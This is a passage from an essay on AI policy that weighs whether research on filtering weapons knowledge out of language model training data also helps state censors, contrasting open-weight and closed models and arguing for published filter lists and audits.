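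One reply is that censors have little need for research on filtering. Chinese companies were already using keyword filters before the main studies of weapons filtering appeared, and governments have easier options. In Ball and Hackemann's own comparison, pretraining filters need the most computing and expertise, while instructions and output filters added to a finished model need little of either. A government can order a company to make its chatbot refuse to discuss a subject. Abandoning work on weapons filters would therefore barely hinder censors, but it could remove one of the few safeguards that open-weight models have. Ball and Hackemann don't want alignment research to stop either. They ask for competition between models, better auditing, public education and more thought about misuse.

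This reply is convincing for closed models but weaker for open-weight ones. Users can fine-tune away a model's refusal to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre, but if the developer filtered out the subject, they have to train the knowledge back in. That would be easy, since accounts of the massacre are plentiful outside China, but most people would never try and might not know that anything was missing. A censor succeeds by misleading most people, so a leaky filter can be good enough for censorship even if it wouldn't stop the few determined people a weapons filter has to stop. Research that makes filters cheaper and more accurate therefore gives censors some help.

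The two uses differ in what the filter removes and who can check it. Ball and Hackemann count a use as clearly wrong if it violates internationally recognised human rights, such as access to information, or serves a few powerful people at the expense of everyone else. A narrow filter for methods of making weapons does neither, but a filter for "harmful content" might, depending on who defines the term. The public can't tell whether it does if the developer publishes only that phrase. When developers publish the subjects they remove and let auditors inspect samples, it is much harder to hide the removal of a political topic among subjects such as pathogens.
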